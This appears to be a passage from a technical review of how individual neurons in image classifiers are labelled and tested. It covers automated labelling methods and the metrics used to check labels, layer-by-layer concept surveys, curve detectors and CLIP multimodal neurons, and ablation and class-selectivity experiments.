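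LINE finds a neuron's label by repeated guessing. It starts with a scoreboard of ten ImageNet class names, five that activate the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. A language model uses the scoreboard to propose a new concept. An image generator makes five pictures of the concept, the program runs them through the network, and the neuron's average activation becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model proposes one broader concept that covers the top three. The label is the concept with the highest score.

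LINE labels a neuron using only its activations, not the network's weights or gradients. For one neuron, an early guess was "pool table", but "weightlifting" activated it more strongly, and the last step suggested "physical exercise". On average, 25 per cent of the concepts LINE found were missing from the predefined vocabularies.

In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) address wrong labels caused by things that often appear together. For example, a neuron that responds to cartons may get the label "cat", because cats in photographs often sit in cartons. For each image that strongly activates the neuron, they use a model such as CLIP to find the most similar image that activates it less than its average. A cat in a carton might be paired with a cat on a sofa. They then give both sets of images to a vision-language model and ask which concepts appear in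 the first set but not the second.

They also use the pairs to choose among candidate labels. CLIP represents each image or text as a vector φ of length 1, and a larger inner product ⟨φ, φ′⟩ means a closer match in meaning. For a strongly activating image x⁺ and its partner x⁻, they compute

v = φ(x⁺) − γ ⟨φ(x⁺), φ(x⁻)⟩ φ(x⁻),

which removes some of what the two images share. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much. Suppose "carton" and "cat" are perpendicular directions, and the first image is 0.6 of the way along "carton" and 0.8 along "cat". Without the correction, "cat" wins by 0.8 to 0.6. If the partner image is purely "cat" and γ is 0.5, the cat component shrinks to 0.4 and "carton" wins. In practice the two directions overlap a little, so a large γ also removes part of the concept one wants to keep.

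Bouanani and colleagues found that their method's labels were more specific and fitted the activations better than those from existing methods. They also applied the method to a network that classifies skin lesions, whose neurons often respond to subtle patterns associated with malignancy. Labels based only on the top images tended to obscure these patterns.

### Agents that run experiments

A person who doubted the label "cat" could test it by showing the network pictures of empty cartons. Since 2024, researchers have used agents built on language models to run such tests. The first for vision networks was MAIA, in which the language model can look at the images that activate a neuron most, generate new images, edit existing ones, and measure the neuron's response to each. For example, it can remove the cat from a picture and check whether the neuron still responds. This is better evidence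 than a match with existing photographs because the agent changes one thing and leaves most of the image the same.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) adds a final check. After the agent reaches a conclusion, it predicts which images should score high and which should score low. If the measured scores do not match, it runs a new round of experiments that takes the mismatch into account. Most runs stop after two to four rounds, and the limit is ten. If no conclusion has passed by then, the agent returns the one whose predictions matched best.

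Barez and colleagues report that current tools for reading a network's internal activity give no clear gains to agents that study language models. In *ANYBOTTLE*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) recommend using agents to name features, but only after cutting a large pool down to the few dozen that a task needs, because testing the whole pool this way would take too many resources. They still want a person to check the names, partly because a classifier can use a correctly named feature for the wrong reason, for example when the feature is a background that happens to accompany a class.

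### Comparing a label with the activations

Any labelling method, including an agent that checks its own labels, can only be checked as well as its score allows. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that nearly all the scores in use compare two lists of numbers. One, the neuron vector, lists the neuron's activation on each input in a dataset. The other, the concept vector, lists whether the label applies to each input, or how likely it is to apply. The concept vector's values may come from human raters, a labelled dataset or another model.

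Their example has six images, showing a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A "pets" neuron is active on the first three, so its vector is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The concept vector for "dog" is (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), and the one for "animal" is all ones. Recall is the share of the neuron's active images to which the label applies. Precision is the share of images with the label on which the neuron is active.

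| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall gives "animal" the same perfect score as "pet", and precision gives perfect scores to "dog" and "cat". Only IoU ranks the right label, "pet", above the others. The raters for *Network Dissection* saw only the patches that activate a unit most, so their answers measure something close to recall, and the 71 per cent figure probably overstates how accurate the labels are.

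Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two tests. In the missing-labels test, they take a concept that fits a neuron well and delete half of its positive labels at random, as if the label were too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they double the number of positive labels by adding them to random inputs, as if the label were too broad. A good metric should give a lower score in both tests. They tried 18 metrics on neurons from vision and language models and on idealised neurons that match a concept perfectly. The figures below are for the real neurons.

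| Metric | Neurons whose score fell with missing labels | Neurons whose score fell with extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |

A metric passed if it scored above 90 per cent on both tests for both kinds of neuron. Five metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity (which measures the angle between the two vectors), IoU, the F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve.

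Most of the other measures failed because they work poorly for rare concepts. Suppose a neuron is active on 10 of 100,000 images and its label is exactly right. Extending the label to 10 wrong images lowers accuracy only from 100 to 99.99 per cent, but lowers IoU from 1 to 0.5. Even correlation fails when half of the inputs are those with the top activations and half are random, a common shortcut in work on language models.

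Passing the tests is a minimum requirement. To compare the metrics further, Oikarinen and colleagues used neurons whose function is known, such as the output neurons of a classifier, and measured how reliably each metric ranked correct labels above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.88, IoU 0.81 and recall 0.67. IoU probably scores lower than correlation partly because it uses a threshold, which discards information about how active the neuron is.

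Calculating correlation requires a concept vector for the whole dataset, which is difficult to get from human raters. In their separate crowd-sourcing study, Oikarinen and colleagues found that raters were wrong about 13 per cent of the time. If 10 of 1,000 images contain the concept, raters with that error rate would mark about 9 of them correctly and about 129 others by mistake. The researchers therefore combine several ratings per image, starting from the assumption that the concept is rare. Combining ratings this way and choosing the images carefully cut the estimated cost of the study from $108,000 to $720.

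Linear Explanations, which describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, performed best overall, ahead of MAIA and the other recent methods based on language models. Two of the researchers, Oikarinen and Weng, had developed the method, and it suits this test because it is fitted to activations across the dataset rather than to the top images. But the test does not seem unfair, since a label that describes only the top images leaves most of a neuron's behaviour unexplained.

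### Testing labels with generated images

Free-text labels are also hard to test because no dataset has examples of every phrase a language model might produce. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) solves this by giving the label to an image generator as a prompt. It records the neuron's activations on the generated images and on a control set of ordinary photographs, then computes two scores. The first, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen generated image activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen control image, so a useless label scores about 0.5. The second, the mean activation difference (MAD), is the average activation on the generated images minus the average on the control images, divided by the standard deviation of the control activations.

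Synthetic images can mislead, as the work on visualisations showed, so Kopf and colleagues checked whether networks respond to generated pictures as they do to photographs. They tested this on output neurons, whose correct labels are known. Activations for the two kinds of picture overlapped heavily, though they were slightly higher for generated pictures. In ResNet-18, correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 and random labels 0.47. They also compared existing labelling methods and found that labels were generally less accurate for lower layers.

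The test can miss that a label is too narrow, however. Generated pictures of dogs will activate the "pets" neuron far more than random photographs do, so "dog" scores about as well as "pet", even though the neuron also responds to cats. More generally, the generator supplies some examples of a concept but does not show where else the concept occurs. In the tests by Oikarinen and colleagues, MAD and CoSy's form of AUC both failed the missing-labels test. Removing half of the labels lowered the AUC score for only 53 per cent of neurons and the MAD score for only 60 per cent.

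Across six networks, Zaigrajew and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.95 for LINE, the highest of the four methods they compared. This measure may favor LINE, which searches for labels whose generated images activate the neuron strongly, because CoSy measures something similar. They also computed a correlation on images, using a vision-language model to estimate how well the label fits each one. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, LINE's AUC was 0.97 and its correlation was about 0.08, still the highest correlation of the four. On two networks trained on scenes, however, an older captioning method called Describe-and-Dissect had higher correlations than LINE despite a lower AUC.

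The correlation of 0.08 may be low partly because the scores from the model that estimates the fit also vary among images that do not contain the concept. Even so, a correlation this close to zero suggests that these labels do not describe most of what the neurons respond to.

### How good are the best matches?

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, makes a similar complaint about *Network Dissection*. Even the best-matched units among its examples reach an IoU of only about 30 per cent, and the paper does not explain why it sets the cut-off at 4 per cent. In ResNet, the most interpretable of the networks, only a small fraction of units pass that cut-off, and only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit. Some concepts match many units, up to 37 for "airplane". Freiesleben concludes that the evidence that single units represent human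 concepts is very weak.

The IoU scores are low partly because the method lets a unit be active on only 0.5 per cent of positions. If a concept covers 5 per cent of them, the IoU cannot exceed 0.1. A unit active on a random 0.5 per cent of positions would have an expected IoU of at most about 0.005 with any given concept, much less than 0.04. Picking the best of 1,197 concepts makes a lucky match more likely, but a consistent IoU of 0.04 probably still means that the unit responds selectively to the concept.

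IoU also penalises a unit for outlining an object poorly, but a unit that responds only to the tails of aircraft could still be a good sign that an aircraft is present. In a VGG-16 scene classifier studied by Bau and colleagues (2020), one unit has an IoU of 9.0 per cent with "airplane". They tested the unit on ImageNet photographs, which the network had not been trained on, by checking only whether its peak activation passed a fixed threshold. It separated the two airplane classes from the rest with a balanced accuracy of 85.6 per cent, the average of its accuracy on airplanes and on everything else.

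This is a reasonable answer to the claim that a 9 per cent overlap means the unit is 91 per cent wrong. But balanced accuracy fails the extra-labels test, and it can be high even when most of the images that pass the threshold are not of airplanes. For a rough calculation, suppose 100,000 images are spread evenly over ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Two of those classes are airplanes, so they would supply 200 of the images. If the unit is right 85.6 per cent of the time on both airplane images and the rest, about 171 airplane images would pass the threshold, along with more than 14,000 others. A higher threshold would exclude many of those others but miss more airplanes. The unit clearly favours airplanes, but calling it an airplane detector suggests that it is more selective than it is.

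Newer methods answer part of the objection. Formulas help when no single word fits, free text helps when the right word is missing from the list, and correlation removes the need for a fixed threshold. But none of them has shown that most units have a short and accurate description. Even with formulas of up to ten concepts, the mean IoU was only 0.099 in the layer that Mu and Andreas studied. Bouanani and colleagues note that only about 20 per cent of neurons met the criteria for being explainable in FALCON, an earlier method that also used contrasting images. The searches may have missed better labels, but many units may not correspond to anything people have a phrase for.

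Freiesleben also asks for evidence that removing or altering the unit changes how the network uses the concept in its predictions. Even a label with a perfect IoU, correlation or CoSy score would not provide this evidence.

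## What do the deeper layers of image classifiers detect?

Once researchers could label units automatically, they surveyed whole networks layer by layer. In image classifiers, the early layers respond mostly to colours and textures, and units that respond to objects become common in the deeper layers.

### From colours to objects

In their longer account of *Network Dissection*, Zhou and colleagues include a table that groups the units of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes by the kind of concept each unit matches. The table covers only units that people could interpret.

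| Kind of concept | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| Interpretable units | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |

In the first layer, 55 of the 57 interpretable units detect colours or textures and 2 detect objects. In the last layer, only 35 of the 194 interpretable units detect colours or textures, while 114 detect objects. Most of the increase in object detectors happens between the second and third layers. Units that detect parts also first appear in the third layer, so the counts alone do not show that the network assembles objects from parts.

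Some units labelled as object detectors in the earliest layers may not detect objects. When raters checked the labels that other people had written for these units, they accepted half of them in the first layer and 68 per cent in the second, compared with 90 per cent in the fifth.

The counts also depend on using only a unit's strongest activations. When Zhou and colleagues loosened the threshold, more units matched general concepts such as colours and textures. One unit that had matched paintings and another that had matched horses both matched "brown" instead. So the label "horse detector" describes the unit's strongest activations, and at lower activations the unit responds to many brown things.

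### What training changes

Zhou and colleagues compared networks by counting the different concepts matched by at least one unit in the last convolutional layer. Networks trained on scenes matched more concepts than networks trained on ImageNet, whose labels name objects. They think this is because a scene contains many objects, so detecting the objects helps a network recognise the scene. Deeper networks also tended to match more concepts; ResNet-152 matched the most and AlexNet the fewest. However, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this count favours networks with more units. VGG-16 matched the most concepts relative to its number of units.

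They also examined networks trained by self-supervision, in which the training task comes from the images themselves and needs no human labels. The tasks included colouring grey pictures, reassembling shuffled pieces and predicting the sounds that go with a video frame. These networks had many texture units and few object units, but the mix varied with the task. The network that coloured grey pictures had almost no colour units, presumably because it never received colour as input, and the network that predicted sounds had some units for objects and parts.

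Networks do seem able to develop object units without labels, though. Bau and colleagues (2020) applied the same method to an image generator trained on unlabelled photographs of kitchens. One of its middle layers had 19 units that matched objects and 41 that matched parts of objects. The early self-supervised networks may have had few object units because they could do their tasks without recognising objects.

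Zhou and colleagues then varied how they trained an AlexNet to classify 205 types of scene. Changing the random starting weights had little effect on the number of detectors. Removing dropout, a technique that switches off random neurons during training, produced more texture units and fewer object units. Adding batch normalisation, which keeps the activations in each layer on a similar scale, greatly reduced the number of detectors, even though accuracy rose from 50.0 to 50.5 per cent. Zhou and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for training to spread a concept over a mixture of units. That cannot fully explain the reduction, because ResNet and DenseNet use batch normalisation as standard and matched the most concepts in the comparison of architectures.

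Widening AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units let it detect many more distinct concepts, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few. Either AlexNet cannot separate more concepts, or more concepts would not help it recognise scenes.

Detectors for objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each, roughly one pass through the training set. Units in the last layer did not start as texture detectors and then turn into object detectors, so the order of concepts across layers is not the order in which they develop. Some units did change their concept. Two first matched roads, and later one matched cars and the other airplanes.

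Retraining a network on a new task changes its units in a similar way. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an ImageNet network on scenes, 139 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer kept their concept. Two dog units became units for horses and cows, and a unit for white dogs became a waterfall unit. The 117 units that changed seem to have carried over mostly visual patterns from the old task. Of these, 47 moved to a concept with a similar shape, 31 to one with a similar texture, 18 to one with similar colours and only 13 to a similar kind of object.

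### The airplane unit

The VGG-16 that Bau and colleagues studied in 2020 has 13 convolutional layers and classifies photographs into 365 types of scene. The 512 units of its last convolutional layer match 51 classes of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, the units match 28 classes of object, 25 parts, 9 materials and 8 colours. The number of parts therefore peaks before the number of object classes, but it falls only slightly by the last layer, while the number of object classes nearly doubles.

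Unit 150 in the last convolutional layer is the airplane detector mentioned earlier. The network had no label for airplanes. Five of its scene types concern aviation (airfield, airport terminal, hangar, landing deck and runway), but photographs of these places do not always include an airplane. The unit still matched airplanes with an IoU of 9.0 per cent and identified ImageNet's airplane classes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6 per cent.

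These two figures are compatible because airplanes are rare in photographs of scenes. This version of the method marks the top 1 per cent of the unit's activations, however little of the dataset shows airplanes. Suppose the dataset has a million pixels and airplanes cover 1,500 of them. The method marks 10,000 pixels, so even if these included every airplane pixel, the IoU would be only 1,500/10,000, or 15 per cent. If they included 950 of the airplane pixels, or 63 per cent, the IoU would be 950/(10,000 + 1,500 − 950), or 9.0 per cent.

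The classification test is also more lenient, because neither a poor outline nor weak responses to other things count against the unit.

The ImageNet result makes it less likely that the unit just responds to airfields, because the network trained on different images and classes. It does not rule this out, since photographs of airliners also tend to include runways and open sky. Bau and colleagues then removed units from this network to test whether its scene labels depend on them.

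### Reading the weights of curve detectors

Matching a unit to labelled images does not show what makes it respond as it does. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) also examined the weights between units in InceptionV1 (another name for GoogLeNet). Their best-studied example is a group of curve detectors in an early layer, 3b, each of which responds to curves at a particular orientation.

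Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, examined ten of these neurons. They chose curves because artificial curves are easy to draw and the layer is close enough to the input to trace every connection back. When they rotated an image that activated one neuron, its response fell and the response of the next neuron in the group rose. Drawings of curves could raise a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average, and changes in colour or brightness made little difference.

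The results were less clear for photographs. One neuron, 3b:379, was active in 11 per cent of cases, usually weakly. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. Nearly all the images with the strongest activations contained curves, but many with weak activations did not seem to. When the images were weighted by activation, those with curves or imperfect curves made up 55 per cent of the total. The researchers attribute the rest to noise and to curves that Cammarata missed, and when they traced the activations back to the layer below, they found faint curves in many of the images. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve can also shift the neurons' responses by several standard deviations.

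The weights provide a different kind of evidence. An earlier layer contains simpler curve detectors, and a 5 by 5 grid of weights connects each one to each curve detector in layer 3b. If the two detectors respond most to curves in similar orientations, the positive weights lie along the shape of the curve, so the weighted sum is high when the earlier detector is active at successive points along that curve. If they respond most to opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative, so a curve bending the opposite way lowers the sum. The pattern of weights rotates with the orientation of the 3b detector.

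Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this account in *Curve Circuits* by setting the weights of a small network by hand according to these rules. Its neurons responded to drawn curves much as InceptionV1's do, across a range of sizes and orientations. This explains more than a label with a high IoU, because it shows that the proposed mechanism is sufficient to produce most of the behaviour. The work took months and covered ten neurons.

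Olah and colleagues found detectors that nobody had thought to look for. Some respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other, which may help the network find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. A fixed list of everyday concepts would probably miss these detectors. In deeper layers, InceptionV1 has separate pathways for dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right. These pathways inhibit each other over three layers and then feed into neurons that respond to heads facing either way.

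Whether a neuron detects a shape or an object is sometimes a matter of judgement. In the layer after 3b, one apparent curve detector also responded at two other orientations. Cammarata and colleagues could not explain this until they looked at the images that activated it most and saw that it was responding to the rims of cups and pans seen from an angle.

Olah and colleagues also saw curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG-19 and a ResNet, though they call this evidence anecdotal. In InceptionV1, the neurons in layer 3b leave gaps between some orientations, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports curve detectors that fill such gaps. These are directions across several neurons, so looking at neurons one at a time would have missed them.

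### Neurons that respond to a picture and a word

CLIP, the model trained to match images with captions, has neurons that respond to a subject in several forms. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied a ResNet-based version of CLIP in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Multimodal neurons*, one neuron responds to a photograph of a spider, the written word "spider", and the comic-book hero Spider-Man, whether drawn or in costume. The summary compares it to a neuron neuroscientists found in a human brain in 2005 that responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name.

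Most earlier object units respond to things that look alike. A spider and the word "spider" look different, but both tend to appear in images whose captions mention spiders, and CLIP is trained to match images to captions.

This also explains some odd mistakes. One neuron responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", and OpenAI reports that activating it can make CLIP label a dog as a piggy bank. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, CLIP identified an apple as an iPod because someone had attached a handwritten note that said "iPod". If the same neurons respond to an object and to its name, the later layers may have little information to distinguish the two.

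Other neurons had associations that could do harm. A "Middle East" neuron was associated with terrorism, and another neuron responded to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. Testing accuracy alone could easily miss these associations.

OpenAI describes most of the neurons in this CLIP model as readily interpretable. It bases this on visualisations and the images that activate each neuron most, which tend to make neurons look more selective than they are. The researchers could not find a "San Francisco" neuron, although CLIP can often recognise photographs of the city. The information it uses to do so must be in the activations, perhaps spread over many neurons.

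*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) later found similar neurons in language models that were trained only on text and then connected to an image encoder. Some of the models' neurons responded to particular content in images, and changing those neurons' activations could remove a concept from the caption.

### Newer networks

In a convolutional network, an early unit's receptive field is often too small to contain a whole object, so we would expect object units to appear in later layers. Vision transformers don't have this limit, because every patch can draw on the whole image from the first layer. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same order holds in transformers, using CLIP-Dissect to label neurons in four transformers with different training and in a ResNet-50.

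The progression from simple to complex features holds in the four transformers that Dorszewski and colleagues studied. Colours were the largest category of neuron labels in the first layer of all four and had almost vanished by the last. Textures were common in the early and middle layers, and objects, animals and plants in the late ones. Neurons in early layers also shared labels more often. In the first layer of the supervised transformer, 19 neurons had the label "green", whereas most labels in late layers occurred only once or twice. To check the pattern without relying on labels, Dorszewski and colleagues used a model trained on human ratings to score the complexity of the images that activated each neuron most. The scores rose steadily through three of the transformers, and less regularly through the fourth, DINOv2.

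They included only neurons whose labels fit better than the average for their layer, a little over 300 of 768. The results therefore show which concepts the better-labelled neurons match, but cannot show whether late layers have more interpretable neurons than early ones.

The older finding about self-supervision needs qualifying. DINOv2 was trained on 142 million images without labels, yet a high proportion of the neurons in its late layers match animals, plants and other natural things. In a transformer trained to fill in hidden parts of images, almost half of the neurons in the middle layers were labeled as textures. As in 2017, the training task seems to matter more than whether people labeled the images.

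Supervised training may still produce more readable features, judging by tests in which Colin and colleagues compared a supervised transformer with newer general-purpose models. The best predictor of readability was how small an area of the image a feature was active in, which correlated at 0.91 with scores on the clicking task. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, scored 79.6 on that task, compared with 71 for DINOv2. The tests covered just six models, so this is only a promising lead.

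Concept counts are hard to compare across studies. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) applied two labelling methods, Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect, to three networks, using the same images and concept list. CLIP-Dissect gave more varied labels on two of the networks but not on the third, ConvNeXt-base. A ranking of networks by how many concepts they match may therefore depend on the labelling method.

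Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared 162 models without labelling their neurons. For each model, they measured how similar every pair of 22,248 photographs was in the second-to-last layer, then broke these similarities down into 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a score, so dimensions from different models can be compared directly. A dimension's universality score measures how consistently it recurs in the other models. The highest universality score was 0.54, on a scale from about 0 (chance) to 1 (a perfect match).

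People then looked at the top images for 1,059 of the dimensions. They could make no sense of 78 per cent of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4 per cent of the most shared. Of the most shared, 80 per cent grouped images at least partly by object or meaning. Neither a model's size nor its accuracy predicted how much it shared with the others. Among 25 networks with the same architecture and training images but different tasks, those trained to recognise objects or scenes had the most widely shared dimensions. Mahner and colleagues also repeated the analysis at three earlier depths, and again found that the dimensions had more to do with objects and meaning towards the end of the network.

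However, the shared dimensions did not contribute more than the others to a model's similarities between images. When Mahner and colleagues removed one dimension at a time, removing a dimension found in only one model caused about as large a loss as removing a shared one. People could not interpret most of the dimensions found in only one model.

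## Does a neuron with a clear meaning matter to the output?

A neuron may match a concept well and still contribute little to the network's output. Researchers have disagreed since 2018 about whether neurons with a clear meaning matter more than others.

### Switching neurons off

The usual test is ablation. The researcher fixes a neuron's activation, or a channel's whole activation map, at a constant value and measures the drop in accuracy.

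The choice of constant affects the result. Zero ablation uses zero, and mean ablation uses the neuron's average activation over a dataset. According to the review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), zero can be a value the neuron rarely takes, so some of the damage may come from giving later layers an unnatural input. However, *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) found that mean ablation did more damage than zero ablation in convolutional networks. This may be because a channel that follows a ReLU is often at zero but rarely has the same weak activation on every image. A newer variant, optimal ablation, uses the constant that damages the network least.

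Redundancy can hide a neuron's role. Suppose two neurons respond to snow and the next layer needs only one of them. The network recognises ski resorts 90 per cent of the time with one or both neurons and 50 per cent with neither. Ablating either neuron alone doesn't change accuracy, so each seems useless, but ablating both lowers accuracy by 40 points. Neuron Shapley addresses this by averaging a neuron's effect over many combinations of the other neurons. In this example, ablating a neuron has no effect if the other is intact and lowers accuracy by 40 points if the other is already ablated, so each gets a score of 20.

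The test must also use a task on which damage can lower the model's score. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-2 small, a language model that scored 0.0 per cent on an arithmetic task, so no ablation could lower its accuracy.

### Class selectivity

Morcos and colleagues tested whether units that favour one class matter more than others. They gave each unit a class selectivity index:

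selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. If these are 9 and 1, the index is (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one class.

A unit can have a clear meaning and still score low on class selectivity. CIFAR-10 has six animal classes and four vehicle classes. Suppose a unit's average activation is 9 for every animal class and 1 for every vehicle class. The unit clearly detects animals, but μ_rest is (5 × 9 + 4 × 1)/9, or about 5.4, so its selectivity index is only about 0.25. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they measured selectivity for classes, not for features in general.

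Researchers ablated units one at a time in three networks: a small one trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They then compared each unit's selectivity with how much ablating it hurt performance on new images, using Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1. On MNIST the correlation was 0.095, so selectivity was almost unrelated to importance. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. On ImageNet, ablating highly selective units did no more damage than ablating others.

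The same paper links tolerance to ablation with generalisation, how well a network classifies images it was not trained on. Networks trained on shuffled labels, which they could only memorise, lost accuracy faster as units were removed. Across 192 CIFAR-10 networks with different training settings, tolerance to ablation correlated at 0.914 with accuracy on new images. Morcos and colleagues suggest that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so removing a random unit is more likely to disrupt something its output depends on. Batch normalisation, which had greatly reduced the number of detectors in the *Network Dissection* experiments, made networks more tolerant of ablation and their units less selective.

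Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that studying such units or their optimal inputs could mislead. The generalisation results only weakly support these conclusions, because the experiments removed units in random order. They show that networks that generalise better depend less on any given unit, but not that selective units are more dispensable than others.

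### Damage to particular classes

Some of the *Network Dissection* researchers replied within months. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) measured how removing a unit affected accuracy on each class. In an AlexNet trained on 365 types of scene, removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. A loss of 23 points in one class lowers the average over 365 classes by only 0.06 points, so it is easy to miss in overall accuracy. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

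The largest drop in accuracy among 365 classes will usually look large, so it should be compared with a baseline. When Zhou and colleagues removed random directions, each a mixture of many units, the worst-hit class generally lost less accuracy than when they removed single units. They also removed several units in succession, each time choosing the one that most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units this way lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random units made almost no difference.

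Zhou and colleagues agreed that class selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's effect on overall accuracy, but found that removing a more selective unit tended to do more damage to the class it affected most. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) describes this correlation as significant but relatively weak, with a magnitude of about 0.22. Some highly selective units were critical to a class, but many were unimportant.

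A unit's meaning seems to be a better guide to which class will lose the most accuracy when the unit is removed than to how much accuracy that class will lose. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the most affected class from how well a unit matched each visual concept. On two networks that were not used in training, the classifier was right 38.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.3 per cent for a random guess among 365 classes.

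### Twenty units for a ski resort

Bau and colleagues ran the most detailed version of this experiment in 2020, on the VGG-16 scene classifier that contains the airplane unit. They set the 512 units in the last convolutional layer to zero one at a time, without retraining the network, and used training images to rank the units by how much removing each one lowered accuracy on each class. They then measured the effects on separate images, so that units that ranked high by luck would not inflate the results.

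Accuracy on a single class is balanced accuracy, as it was for the airplane unit, so chance is 50 per cent. The four most important units for "ski resort" respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units left in the layer | "Ski resort" accuracy (chance 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 scenes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
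| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The network can barely recognise ski resorts without 20 of its 512 units, though it does almost as well as before on scenes in general. If it keeps only those 20, it still recognises ski resorts but hardly anything else. Bau and colleagues found similar results for other classes. Removing the 20 most important units for each class cut accuracy on that class to 53.0 per cent on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by an average of only 3.6 points.

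Bau and colleagues chose these units by how much damage removing them did, not by their labels. The experiment therefore shows that each class depends on a small part of the layer. It does not show that every unit with a clear label is important. However, units that were important to many classes matched concepts better than units that were important to one class or none. This may help explain the earlier results. A snow unit is probably useful for several wintry scenes, so its class selectivity would be lower than its clear meaning suggests.

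In another experiment, they chose units by their labels and removed the 20 that best matched trees from one layer of an image generator trained on photographs of churches. Over 10,000 generated images, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3 per cent. Buildings stayed in place, and the generator filled in the parts of them that trees had hidden. Turning on 20 door units added doors to buildings but almost never to trees or the sky. This is stronger evidence that the labels describe what the units do. However, almost half of the tree area remained, so other units must also help to draw trees.

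### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation removes a neuron from a network that learned to work with it. It cannot show whether the network needed to develop selective neurons in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, tested this by changing what training rewards:

loss = classification error − α × average selectivity.

A term in the loss, weighted by α, discourages selective units when α is negative and encourages them when α is positive. With α = 0, a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, had an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6 per cent. Lowering selectivity to 0.22 raised accuracy to 53.6 per cent. At 0.12, accuracy was about the same as with α = 0, and below about 0.10 it fell. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage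 points. Increasing selectivity reduced accuracy in every network tested.

Training might have spread the selectivity over mixtures of units instead of removing it. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the mixture with the highest possible selectivity. This maximum also fell as they penalised selectivity more, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. The exception matters because the ski-resort results come from the last convolutional layer of a network.

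These experiments do not contradict those of Bau and colleagues. A network can learn to classify images with few class-selective units, but an ordinary network may still depend on the ones it has. The result also concerns selectivity for classes, not for simpler features. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study by Ukita in which removing units highly selective for edge orientation did more damage than removing less selective ones.

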